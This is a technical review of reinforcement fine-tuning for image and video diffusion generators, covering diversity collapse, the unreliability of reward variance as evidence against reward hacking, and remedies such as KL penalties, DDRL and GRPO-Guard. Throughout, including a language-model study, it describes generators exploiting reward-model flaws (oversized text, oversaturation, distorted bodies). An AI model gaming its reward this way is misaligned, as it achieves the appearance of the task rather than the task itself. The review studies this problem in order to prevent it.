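The images can still become less varied because the network controls the mean of each step. Suppose an "image" is a single number, made in one step as x₀ = a·x₁ + 0.1·ε, where x₁ and ε both have variance 1. The variance of x₀ is then a² + 0.01. If training reduces a from 1 to 0, this variance drops from 1.01 to 0.01, while the entropy of the step and of the whole path stays the same.

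Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in training. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network, the VAE, decodes into pixels. Entropy and variance in this compressed space stayed almost constant, while the variance of the images fell, both in pixels and in the features the reward model extracts from them. The standard deviation of the rewards also fell, and RewardDance treats the spread of rewards as a sign of exploration.

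### Does the policy gradient seek a single mode?

To explain the collapse, Tan and colleagues rewrite the policy gradient in terms of a target distribution. Let p_old be the generator that made the current batch and A the advantage of each image. The target gives more weight to images with high advantages:

p_A ∝ p_old · exp(A)

Solving this for A and substituting the result into the policy gradient gives

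∇J = ∇[−KL(p ‖ p_A) + KL(p ‖ p_old)]

The first term pulls the generator towards the target. The paper calls this kind of divergence mode-seeking because a generator that cannot match every peak of a target tends to concentrate on a few. The paper describes the second term as keeping the generator close to its previous version.

However, the second term has a plus sign, so it rewards the generator for moving away from its previous version. The term has no effect at the start of an update, when the two versions are identical, and GRPO's clipping limits the movement after that. The mode-seeking argument is also incomplete, because a flexible enough generator could match the target exactly and keep all its peaks.

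Repeated updates explain the collapse more clearly. Each update's target is the KL-regularised optimum with β = 1, but with the previous generator in place of the original and the advantage in place of the reward. If every update reached its target and the three images above kept the same rewards, the exponents would add up. One update would produce the row for β = 1, two the row for β = 0.5, and ten the row for β = 0.1. In real training the advantages change and the updates are smaller, but the reference point still moves with each update, so a series of mild changes can add up to a collapse. A KL penalty measured against a fixed copy of the original generator, as in Flow-GRPO, counteracts this.

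Sampling makes the problem worse. The generator can learn only from the images in its current batch, so if a good kind of image is missing from the batch, that update does not reinforce it.

### Rewarding variety that an encoder can see

Tan and colleagues propose a replacement measure called perceptual entropy. They decode the partly denoised image and the mean from which the noise moved it, then pass both through an image encoder φ, such as the one in PickScore. Apart from a constant, perceptual entropy is the average of

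‖φ(xₜ₋₁) − φ(μ)‖² / (2σₜ²Δt)

Perceptual entropy (H_perc) measures how far the sampler's noise moves an image in the encoder's features. This distance shrinks when different noise no longer changes the visible content. During training, the reward R roughly followed R = −a·exp(H_perc) + b, where a and b are fitted constants. Higher reward therefore went with lower perceptual entropy, as earlier work found for policy entropy in language models.

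The name is slightly misleading because the score isn't the true entropy of the features. The formula treats the features as if they had the same simple Gaussian noise as the compressed image. The score also measures variation around one sampling step, not the difference between two finished images.

The team used it to build two remedies. The perceptual entropy constraint (Perc-EC) adds a bonus to an image's reward when the noise has moved the image far in the encoder's feature space. The perceptual VAE constraint (Perc-VC) gives the same bonus but subtracts the size of the movement in the compressed space, so it favours noise that changes the visible content more than the size of that movement would suggest. Both add the bonus before GRPO compares the images in a group. Adding it as a separate loss had made training unstable.

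The main test used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev on PickScore. To measure variety, the team generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and used DINO, a general vision network, to compare them. The table's last column gives the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set is equivalent to. For the two remedies, the table shows the versions that used PickScore's encoder, and λ is the weight of the bonus.

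| Training | PickScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward | DINO distance | Distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.226 | 5.84 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 6.31 | 1.38 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| With KL penalty | 0.233 | 6.00 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| With policy-entropy bonus | 0.240 | 5.97 | 1.36 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 6.41 | 1.45 | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 6.24 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 6.4 |
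| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 6.39 | 1.49 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 | 0.240 | 6.21 | 1.34 | 0.73 | 5.4 |

As the derivation predicts, the ordinary policy-entropy bonus did not preserve variety. With the weaker form of Perc-VC, the generator reached a higher PickScore than with plain Flow-GRPO and lost less variety. It kept as much variety as with the KL penalty and reached a much higher reward, though the team tested only one KL strength. The stronger forms of both remedies produced more variety than the original generator but lost part of the gain in PickScore.

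Some of the extra variety may come from exploiting the new bonus. With the stronger Perc-VC, the number of distinct images rose from 2.6 to 7.3 when measured with CLIP, but only from 5.1 to 5.4 when measured with DINO. The bonus used PickScore's encoder, a fine-tuned CLIP. When the bonus used DINO instead, the count was higher with DINO (6.9) than with CLIP (3.9). The generator seems to vary most in the features the bonus measures, so an encoder not used in training gives a fairer measure of variety.

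Human judgements support the gain in variety. Twenty volunteers compared sets of images from Perc-EC and Flow-GRPO. In 82% of 100 judgements they found the Perc-EC set more varied, and in 64% they preferred it overall. For image quality, they favoured Perc-EC in 38% and Flow-GRPO in 43%. The judgements covered only 20 pairs of sets, with five volunteers judging each pair, so they are not independent.

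On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Perc-EC reached 0.97 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. The paper reports no variety measurements for this generator, so it is unclear whether Perc-EC also preserves variety when a detector provides the reward. Training curves for the video generator Wan2.1 show that variety within each group of clips fell under Flow-GRPO, but Perc-EC preserved it while the reward still rose.

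### Does training find new successes?

A higher score can mean that the generator more often makes good images it could already make, or that it now makes good images it previously could not. Zhang and Liu call these sharpening and unlocking. To tell them apart, they generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts before and after Flow-GRPO training, using the same starting noise both times. None of the prompts had appeared in training.

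Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct. If m of n images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. With 4 correct images out of 32, a random choice of 8 would include at least one correct image about 70% of the time. If training only sharpens a skill, the original generator should match the trained one when it gets a few more attempts, and pass@32 should barely change.

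| Skill | One image, before | One image, after | 32 images, before | 32 images, after | Original attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% | 5 |
| Colours on two objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% | 8 |
| Positions | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% | over 32 |
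| All prompts | 51% | 91% | 92% | 99% | 31 |

Training made the generator more reliable at the first four skills. It could already solve nearly all of these prompts within 32 attempts before training, so there were few new ones for it to learn to solve. The overall figure of 31 attempts is misleading because most skills need 10 or fewer, while positions need far more.

Position prompts show a different pattern. The original generator failed 31 of the 100 position prompts in all 32 attempts, while the trained one solved those 31 prompts 93% of the time. Zhang and Liu then drew 128 images per prompt from the original generator. At least one was correct for 89% of position prompts, compared with 94% for the trained generator with a single image per prompt. The original generator never solved the other 11 prompts, but 128 failures only suggest a success rate below about 2.3%. The images that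 the trained generator produces may therefore have been very rare before training rather than impossible.

The strongest evidence for unlocking is that the final success rate on positions hardly depended on how often the original model had solved a prompt. Prompts it had solved 0, 1–2, 3–8 or 9–16 times in 32 attempts ended at 93%, 91%, 97% and 95%, respectively. For the other skills, the same groups ended at 31%, 44%, 82% and 93%, so prompts that started with few successes remained harder.

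When every image in a group has the wrong arrangement, the generator can still learn to draw both objects, since the reward gives partial credit for them, but it cannot learn where to put them. A group of 24 images contains no correct image 1.5% of the time when the success rate is 16%, and 79% of the time when it is 1%. Zhang and Liu suggest that the generator learns the arrangement from other prompts in these cases. Because it uses the same weights for all prompts, success with "left of" for some objects can carry over to others.

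Their smaller training run on position prompts gives this some support. They excluded 20 of the 80 object types from training and tested prompts that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts.

| Images used in training | Success, both objects practised | Success, at least one object not practised |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 3% | 2% |
| 44,000 | 14% | 5% |
| 78,000 | 45% | 13% |
| 95,000 | 41% | 13% |

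At 26,000 images into training, the generator had made almost no discoveries, and the original could have matched its gain on position prompts with only one or two extra attempts. An early rise in reward is therefore weak evidence of a new ability. Later discoveries mainly involved objects that the generator had practised. This was a single run, so the timing may not be typical.

Overall, most of the improvement came from making existing successes more frequent. Choosing the best of 8 images from the original generator, with the same detector as judge, recovered 41% of the gain on positions and 90% of the gain on the other five skills. Positions accounted for 35% of the total gain.

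The same detector supplied the reward and scored these successes, which may exaggerate the discoveries. For "a dog right of a tie", the original generator usually drew a dog wearing a tie. For "a book above a laptop", it drew a book lying on the laptop, often hiding the laptop, though some people might accept that picture. The trained generator learned to draw the two objects apart on a plain background, which is also the easiest layout for a detector to check.

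Correct images also became less varied. The average visual distance between correct images for the same prompt fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so the removal of varied mistakes explains little of the overall drop in variety. On prompts about position, the generator tended to repeat one standard layout whatever the starting noise.

The run without a KL penalty shows both sides of the trade-off in the exp(r/β) formula. With the penalty, the generator kept drawing "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector rejects, so all 32 attempts failed. Without the penalty, it drew an animal and succeeded every time. On "a white sandwich", the original generator succeeded 28% of the time. Training with the penalty raised this to 84%, but training without it lowered it to 3%. Success rates fell more than 10 percentage points below the original generator's on ten prompts without the penalty and on one with it.

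### What differs under ReFL

RewardDance used ReFL, so the findings on GRPO apply to it only partly. GRPO needs differences among sampled images, but ReFL can learn from a single image by following the reward model's gradient, so a loss of variety doesn't remove its training signal. ReFL's update also doesn't use the probability of a sampling step, so it doesn't involve policy entropy.

ReFL also differs from GRPO in how it treats good images that score lower than others. Suppose a generator produces either a photograph that scores 0.8 or a watercolour that scores 0.9 for the same prompt. GRPO gives the photograph a negative advantage and makes it rarer, even if nothing is wrong with it. ReFL updates the generator to raise each image's own score, so the generator might keep producing both styles for longer.

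They might still merge eventually. The collapse lemma also applies to ReFL, although mixing in the original pretraining loss, as Xu and colleagues did, works against the narrowing. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Stable Diffusion XL was trained on PickScore with DRaFT, a closely related gradient method, and its pictures of an astronaut riding a unicorn lost nearly all variation in pose and background. The gradient passed through only the last sampling step, although according to the paper, early steps determine an image's broad content and late steps add detail. The broad content probably changed because one network performs every step, so a gradient from the last step also changes the early ones.

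Discovery may be harder with ReFL than with GRPO. ReFL's gradient describes a small change to the current image, and small changes to an image of a dog wearing a tie are unlikely to move the tie to the other side of the picture. GRPO can reinforce the rare sample in which the dog and tie are already apart. This is a conjecture, because Zhang and Liu analysed only Flow-GRPO. Measuring each skill's pass@k before and after ReFL training would test it.

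## Does a high reward variance show resistance to exploitation?

In RewardDance, Wu and colleagues treat high variance in reward scores during training as proof that their large reward models resist hacking. They argue that scores varied more late in training when the reward model was larger, that wide variation means the generator is still exploring, and that a generator still exploring has not settled into exploiting its reward model. The paper reports no pass@k figures and no direct measurement of how varied the generator's outputs are.

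### The curves behind the claim

Wu and colleagues plotted the reward during ReFL training for each reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters. A solid line shows the smoothed reward, a pale band shows the range of the raw values, and bubbles show the variance within a sliding window of 1,000 training iterations. The smoothed reward rises at every model size. The band narrows early and almost disappears late in training for the smallest reward models, but stays wide for the 26-billion-parameter model. Variance late in training and human ratings both increase with reward-model size. The video runs follow the same pattern, although the team recorded fewer data points for them.

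Another chart compares a regressive and a generative reward model, both with 2 billion parameters. The generative model's scores vary more and grow more favourably, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust against reward hacking.

There is a reasonable case that high reward variance shows resistance to exploitation. A generator that always draws the same picture for a prompt will always get the same score for it, so a collapse should reduce the variance. Tan and colleagues observed this under Flow-GRPO, where the variance of the rewards fell along with the variety of the images. In the comparison across reward-model sizes, the generator, the training method and the form of the score stayed the same, and the runs with the least variance ended with the lowest human ratings. If a small reward model gives nearly every image a high score while people see little improvement, the generator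 may well be exploiting the reward model.

### Which differences enter the variance?

The total variance of the scores r over many prompts c has two parts:

Var(r) = average over prompts of Var(r | c) + variance over prompts of mean(r | c)

The first part measures how much the scores vary among images for the same prompt. The second measures how much the average score varies between prompts. The table shows three generators, each making images for two equally common prompts.

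| Images for prompt A | Images for prompt B | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated image, scoring 0.2 | One repeated image, scoring 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Varied images, all scoring 0.5 | Varied images, all scoring 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half score 0.2, half 0.8 | Half score 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The first generator has collapsed completely but has the same total variance as the third. The second makes varied images but has no reward variance, because the differences between them do not affect the score.

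Wu and colleagues describe high reward variance as a sign that the generator keeps its outputs diverse across prompts. But a collapsed generator's outputs can also vary across prompts, if it draws one particular dog for every dog prompt and one particular bicycle for every bicycle prompt. To detect a collapse, they would need the reward variance within each prompt, which they do not report separately.

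A larger reward model could easily increase the variance in reward between prompts. Suppose the generator draws single objects well but usually fails when asked for five. A reward model that can count will score the two kinds of prompt very differently, while one that cannot count may give them similar scores. The model that can count is better, but we cannot tell from its higher variance whether the generator is exploring.

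The sliding window adds variance from changes over time. If the average score rises steadily by D within a window, the rise adds D²/12 to the variance. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.0075, so a run that is still improving will show more variance than one that has levelled off. The training method may also add variance. If ByteDance kept the randomly chosen stopping step of the original ReFL, some scored predictions were less complete than others, and a reward model more sensitive to blur would produce more variable scores from the same generator.

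### A score near 1 has little room to vary

RewardDance's reward is a probability, which limits its variance. For any score r between 0 and 1, r² is never larger than r. If the mean score is m, the mean of r² is therefore at most m, and

Var(r) = mean(r²) − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

The variance reaches this limit only when every score is exactly 0 or 1. A mean of 0.8 allows a variance of up to 0.16, but a mean of 0.98 allows at most 0.02. If a reward model's scores approach 1 early in training, they must therefore have low variance from then on, however varied the images are.

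The practical effect can be stronger than this limit suggests. The "yes" probability p changes with the internal score z at the rate p(1 − p), so the same small spread in z produces a standard deviation in p about eight times as large at p = 0.8 as at p = 0.98, and a variance about 67 times as large. Two reward models could therefore separate images equally well by internal score and still have bubbles of very different sizes.

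Dividing the variance by m(1 − m), the largest variance possible for a reward between 0 and 1 with mean m, gives a rough correction. In an invented example, a small reward model has a late mean of 0.98 and a variance of 0.005, while a large one has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.03. The large model's variance is six times as large, but it is only 19% of the maximum at its mean, compared with 26% for the small model. The correction can therefore reverse a comparison.

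Larger reward models probably saturate later. They may detect more faults, and in RewardDance they also select the reference images, so a better model may select images that are harder to beat. Li and colleagues' curves for video generators also level off later with a larger judge.

Saturation can be a result of hacking. *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator trained with Flow-GRPO on a reward for readable text, scored by a text-recognition program. The generator learned to enlarge and straighten the lettering until the reward reached its maximum of 1.0. The text then dominated the pictures, which lost detail and matched their prompts less well. But a score can also saturate because the generator has learned the task, so low variance alone is not enough to distinguish hacking from learning. For example, the generator that Zhang and Liu examined drew single objects correctly 98% of the time,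 so a right-or-wrong score for this skill would have a variance of at most 0.02.

### Different scales for the same images

Reward models can also differ in how widely they spread their scores for the same images. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) scored 307,772 images from four strong generators with both PickScore and GenEval 2. Across the generators, the standard deviation was 4.5% to 4.8% of the mean for PickScore and 17.7% to 22.5% for GenEval 2. Because the images were the same, the difference came entirely from the scorers.

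Yu and Lu conclude that PickScore has saturated on strong generators. This is less certain, because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero, so these percentages are partly arbitrary. Their comparison of PickScore with GenEval 2 is more informative. The two metrics agreed on the better image in only 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs of images for the same prompt, where chance would give 50%. The variation in PickScore was therefore only weakly related to whether an image contained what the prompt asked for.

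Calibration has a similar effect on generative reward models. Suppose three images have internal scores of −1, 0 and 1. Their "yes" probabilities are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, with a variance of 0.036. A more confident reward model might double the internal scores to −2, 0 and 2. The probabilities become 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, and the variance rises to 0.097. The second model ranks the images in the same order, but its variance is 2.7 times as high.

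This problem is worst in the comparison at 2 billion parameters, because a regressive score has no fixed unit. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, and RewardDance does not mention putting the two kinds of score on a common scale. The paper also gives no human ratings for the 2-billion-parameter regressive model. It does compare the two kinds of reward model on single images at 8 billion parameters, where their generators' ratings differ by less than a point.

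### Variance that comes from errors

A generator can explore widely and still exploit its reward model. For example, a generator might oversaturate every picture while its reward model overrates saturation in landscapes but not in portraits. If it produces equal numbers of each, and landscapes score 0.95 and portraits 0.35, the variance is 0.09 even though every landscape's score is inflated.

Part of the variance may consist of the errors that a generator learns to exploit. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models*, a paper on language models, that variance helps when it separates better answers from worse ones and harms when it separates equally good ones. When they asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, Skywork, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, both correct answers. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock,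 a wrong answer, which is higher than Farah's score.

Two measures separate these effects. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the reward model scores the better of two answers higher. *Specificity* is the probability that it gives two equally good answers the same score, within a chosen tolerance. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability but poor specificity.

In their simplest mathematical model, answers are either good or bad, the reward for a good one is higher by s on average, and each score also contains an error spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. Every good answer therefore scores higher than every bad one. If half the answers are good, the real difference in quality contributes a variance of s²/4 and the errors contribute s²/12, a quarter of the total. Late in training, once 95% of the answers are good, the real difference contributes only 0.0475s², while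 the errors still contribute s²/12, which is now 64% of the total. If scores still vary widely at the end of training, most of that variance may therefore come from errors.

Viswanathan and colleagues call these errors learnable because the errors often correlate with features such as style. They trained a language model on a reward for following instructions mixed with an irrelevant reward for style. The model over-optimised for style and followed instructions less well. When they grouped similar scores and treated them as ties, the model still followed instructions well. Removing the variance between similar scores reduced reward hacking, which suggests that more variance is not always a good sign.

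### Variance and the speed of learning

The best-developed theory of reward variance concerns how fast a model learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton define the reward variance for a prompt as half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the current language model. They put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

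If every likely answer has almost the same reward, the upward and downward adjustments of policy-gradient training nearly cancel. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already proved that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does. That did not rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives are small too, so training cannot speed up suddenly. If V is the average reward variance under the starting model, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

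V^(−1/3)

Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy.

An accurate reward model can still have low reward variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores good answers 0.501 and bad ones 0.500 is perfectly accurate but provides almost no gradient. Under simplified assumptions, Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can raise the gold reward quickly if it gives the right answer a high score. They also proved that which reward model works better can depend on the language model being trained, since the same reward model may separate one language model's likely answers well and another's poorly.

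To test the theory, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold reward. They trained the proxies on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward, which kept the ranking of answers but reduced the differences between their scores. The table shows some of these rewards.

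| Reward used for training | Reward variance at the start | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For about the first two passes through the data, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. After one pass, the starting reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with improvement in the reward used for training and 0.83 with improvement in the gold reward.

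However, with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one that induced the highest variance in every language model also produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. High variance had made training fast, but the reward model's errors led much of the change in the wrong direction.

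These results do not support Wu and colleagues' inference. They concern the variance at the start of training, whereas RewardDance relies on the variance near the end. They also limit how soon a reward can rise, not how far it can rise before true quality falls. If anything, low variance should delay every change in the model, including hacking. *MMR1* (2025), on models that reason about images and text, gives a similar theorem, in which the guaranteed improvement on a prompt grows in proportion to its reward variance. This theorem also concerns only improvement in the reward, whether or not the reward tracks true quality.

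The proofs cover policy gradients but not ReFL, which does not rely on reward differences between samples. But ReFL also slows down when the "yes" probability saturates, and this may explain the results with small reward models. Their scores may have reached the ceiling early, leaving the generator with almost no gradient and little further improvement. In that case, the small models provided too little training signal, and the generators had not necessarily hacked them.

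### When similar scores do encourage hacking

Low variance is more directly linked to hacking under GRPO, because dividing by each group's standard deviation σ can turn small errors in the scores into large updates. *Pref-GRPO* calls the result an "illusory advantage". Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images for a prompt, and, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient's size is proportional to 1/σ. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also concludes that this division can greatly overestimate advantages, and recommends leaving out prompts whose images have low reward variance.

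*GARDO* (2025) tested the explanation by removing the division. This reduced hacking and improved scores on metrics not used in training, while the proxy reward stayed high. Some hacking remained, so the division can be only part of the cause.

Other papers describe the opposite danger. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) warns that training stagnates once the rewards within a group no longer differ, regardless of image quality. *Expand and Prune* (2025) likewise finds that clustered rewards weaken the training signal. Both dangers can be real, because nearly equal scores may carry little useful signal but still produce full-sized advantages.

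A narrow spread of rewards within a prompt is a legitimate warning sign in GRPO, which divides by that spread when it computes advantages. RewardDance's ReFL training does not do this division, and its charts combine different prompts, so this mechanism does not explain its results.

A wider spread of rewards does not necessarily mean that the generator explores more. *Pref-GRPO* replaces each image's score with the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of its group. If the comparisons rank eight images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the variance is 0.107 whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all.

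### Measurements that would make variance informative

The safest reading of RewardDance's curves is that the larger reward models kept giving the generator's images different scores for longer. This matters because a reward model that scores every image alike cannot guide training. The team would need further measurements at each checkpoint to connect the variance with exploration or reward hacking.

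The team could start by generating, say, 16 images for each of 100 fixed prompts and reporting the variance within and between prompts separately. Using the internal score z instead of the probability would avoid the ceiling. To account for differences in calibration, the team could divide each reward model's variance by the variance it gives to the original generator's images. It could also use one reward model to score the images from all five runs, so that any difference in spread would come from the images.

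A measure of perceptual diversity between finished images would then show whether the images for a prompt look different, which reward scores cannot establish. Perceptual entropy does not measure this diversity. Finally, an independent judge would have to rate the images throughout training. People would be the best choice, or a model of a different kind from the reward model, since the common reward models that Hong and colleagues tested all failed to penalise malformed objects.

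The table shows how these measurements could be read together when the proxy reward has risen.

| Reward spread within prompts | Perceptual diversity | Independent judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | High | Better | Real gain, variety preserved |
| Wide | High | Worse | Exploitation without collapse |
| Wide | Low | Either | Reward model overreacts to small differences |
| Narrow | High | Better | Real gain, score near its ceiling |
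| Narrow | Low | Better | Real gain with diversity collapse |
| Narrow | Low | Worse | Exploitation with diversity collapse |

Reward variance can be high or low both when gains are real and when the model is exploiting the reward, and only the judge distinguishes the two cases. For example, exploitation came with a loss of diversity in *GARDO*'s comparison run without a KL penalty. The run had a high proxy reward but scored poorly on diversity, an aesthetics predictor and HPSv3, none of which had served as the reward.

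A different property of the reward model may give a more direct warning than variance. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* measures how far the score drops when a small, deliberately chosen change is made to the image:

S = average of [r(x) − lowest r(x + ε) for any change ε smaller than ρ]

A large S means that tiny pixel changes can alter the reward a lot, which a gradient method could exploit. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT, a gradient method like ReFL, higher sharpness went with lower scores from PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This setup is closer to RewardDance's than the GRPO experiments are. But any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, so the result does not show that sharpness causes hacking. Sharpness also depends on the scale of the score. Measured on a "yes" probability close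 to 1, it could look low because the probability hardly responds to the internal score, so comparing RewardDance's models would again require z.

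## How does reward-model size compare with other ways to limit over-optimisation?

A larger reward model can limit over-optimisation by scoring images more accurately. Most other remedies keep the same reward model and change how training uses it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish between reducing what the reward leaves out and controlling optimisation pressure. Remedies that only change how training uses the reward model often need less compute, but they cannot correct a reward model that prefers the wrong image.

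The exp(r/β) formula for the ideal generator under a KL penalty shows the difference. As *GARDO* points out, two images then appear in the ratio

p\*(x₁)/p\*(x₂) = p₀(x₁)/p₀(x₂) · exp((r̃(x₁) − r̃(x₂))/β)

Suppose the original generator makes a natural photograph and an oversaturated one equally often, and the reward model wrongly scores the oversaturated one a point higher. With β at 0.5, the ideal generator makes the oversaturated version 7.4 times as often as the natural one. With β at 2, the ratio falls to 1.6. The stronger penalty reduces the effect of the scoring error, but it weakens correct preferences just as much. A reward model that ranked the two photographs correctly would make the natural one more common at either value of β.

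### Keeping the generator close to its starting point

In Flow-GRPO, the KL penalty preserved image quality at the same GenEval score, but training took longer. Developers also have to choose the penalty's strength for each task. *GDRO* tested this with its own training method, described below, in which β plays a role similar to that strength. When the reward was for readable text, a β of 6 raised the reward quickly but quality then dropped, while 12 gave stable training. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and 4 led to collapse. This is probably because correcting letters changes only a small part of an image, whereas correcting counts and positions changes the layout and so needs a looser limit.

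A KL penalty may also reduce performance somewhat. *iADD* (2026) compared training methods at equal reward and at equal diversity. The penalty reduced reward hacking, but the penalised generator did not match one trained with the paper's own method and no penalty.

*GARDO* therefore applies the penalty mainly to images whose reward is uncertain, since correct reward differences need no penalty. It also updates the reference copy of the generator during training. Both changes carry a risk, because uncertainty estimates often miss errors that several reward models share, and updating the reference allows many small changes to add up. The penalty can also vary over the denoising steps. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues describes DiverseGRPO, which uses a stronger penalty in the early steps that determine layout, and reports 13% to 18% more diversity at equal quality.

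The usual penalty compares denoising steps, so it can penalise a change of path that leaves the finished images the same. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, keep this penalty but add a reward based on the finished images. In one version, the addition for image x is

−λ · z(x) · z̄

where z(x) is a vector of perceptual features with length 1, z̄ is the average vector of the other images for the prompt, and λ sets the strength. An image that resembles the others scores lower. With this version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.96 on text rendering with 17% more diversity than under the KL penalty alone, for 1% more training time. Another version compares the images with the original generator's in the compressed latent space. It reached 0.95 on GenEval with 9% more diversity, for 7% more time. Like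 the perceptual-entropy bonuses of Tan and colleagues, these additions protect variety and do not correct the reward model's ranking.

### Anchoring to data

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DDRL, a method that keeps the generator close to a dataset instead of to the original generator. DDRL adds the ordinary diffusion loss on real or synthetic data to the reinforcement learning objective. This corresponds to penalising the forward KL divergence, KL(p_data ‖ p), where p is the trained generator's distribution. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ p₀), where p₀ is the original generator's distribution.

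The direction of the divergence matters when a generator drops a kind of image. Suppose the data and the original generator's output are both half photographs and half watercolours, and after training only 1% of the output is watercolours. The reverse divergence is then 0.64 and the forward one 1.61. As the share of watercolours falls to zero, the reverse divergence levels off at 0.69, but the forward one grows without limit.

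Forward KL penalises new faults less than reverse KL does. If half of a generator's outputs still followed the data and the other half were pure noise, the forward divergence would be only 0.69, while the reverse would be infinite. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason to expect DDRL to preserve variety than to expect it to prevent reward hacking. Ye and colleagues nevertheless report that DDRL is robust to hacking, based on image and video experiments that took over a million H100 GPU hours.

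ReFL applied the same principle before DDRL by mixing in the pretraining loss. DDRL requires suitable data, but it may remove the need for a separate supervised fine-tuning stage. Ye and colleagues applied it directly to a pretrained video generator and obtained VideoAlign rewards comparable to those of a generator that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning. The diffusion losses were also similar, at 0.119 and 0.121.

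### Repairing GRPO's clipping

Some over-optimisation comes from the training algorithm. GRPO compares the new probability of each denoising step with its old probability, and clips the ratio to limit the update. For a good image, clipping should stop the update once the ratio is slightly above 1. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that this almost never happens in Flow-GRPO. If training has moved the mean of a step by Δμ, the logarithm of the ratio is

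ln ratio = −‖Δμ‖²/(2σₜ²Δt) − Δμ·ε/(σₜ√Δt)

The second term averages zero, but the first is always negative, so the typical ratio falls below 1. In theory the ratio should still average exactly 1, because a few large values offset many small ones, but the measured average was lower. Training therefore continued to reinforce good images after the clip should have stopped it.

GRPO-Guard removes the first term and rescales the second, which leaves −Δμ·ε. It also evens out the size of the updates across denoising steps, reducing the variation from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold. The table compares runs with the same number of steps and no KL penalty. The gold score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.

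| Generator | Training reward | Reward, old clipping | Gold, old clipping | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Readable text | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
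| FLUX.1-dev | Readable text | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

The GRPO-Guard run had a higher gold score in every pair, at nearly the same training reward. These runs also used lower learning rates, which may explain part of the difference. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion still ended 11% below its starting quality.

The gold score can rise even when the images have serious faults. In the PickScore results, it rose even with the old clipping, although the generator was drawing distorted bodies and producing nearly identical faces from different starting noise. The three gold scorers probably share some of PickScore's preferences.

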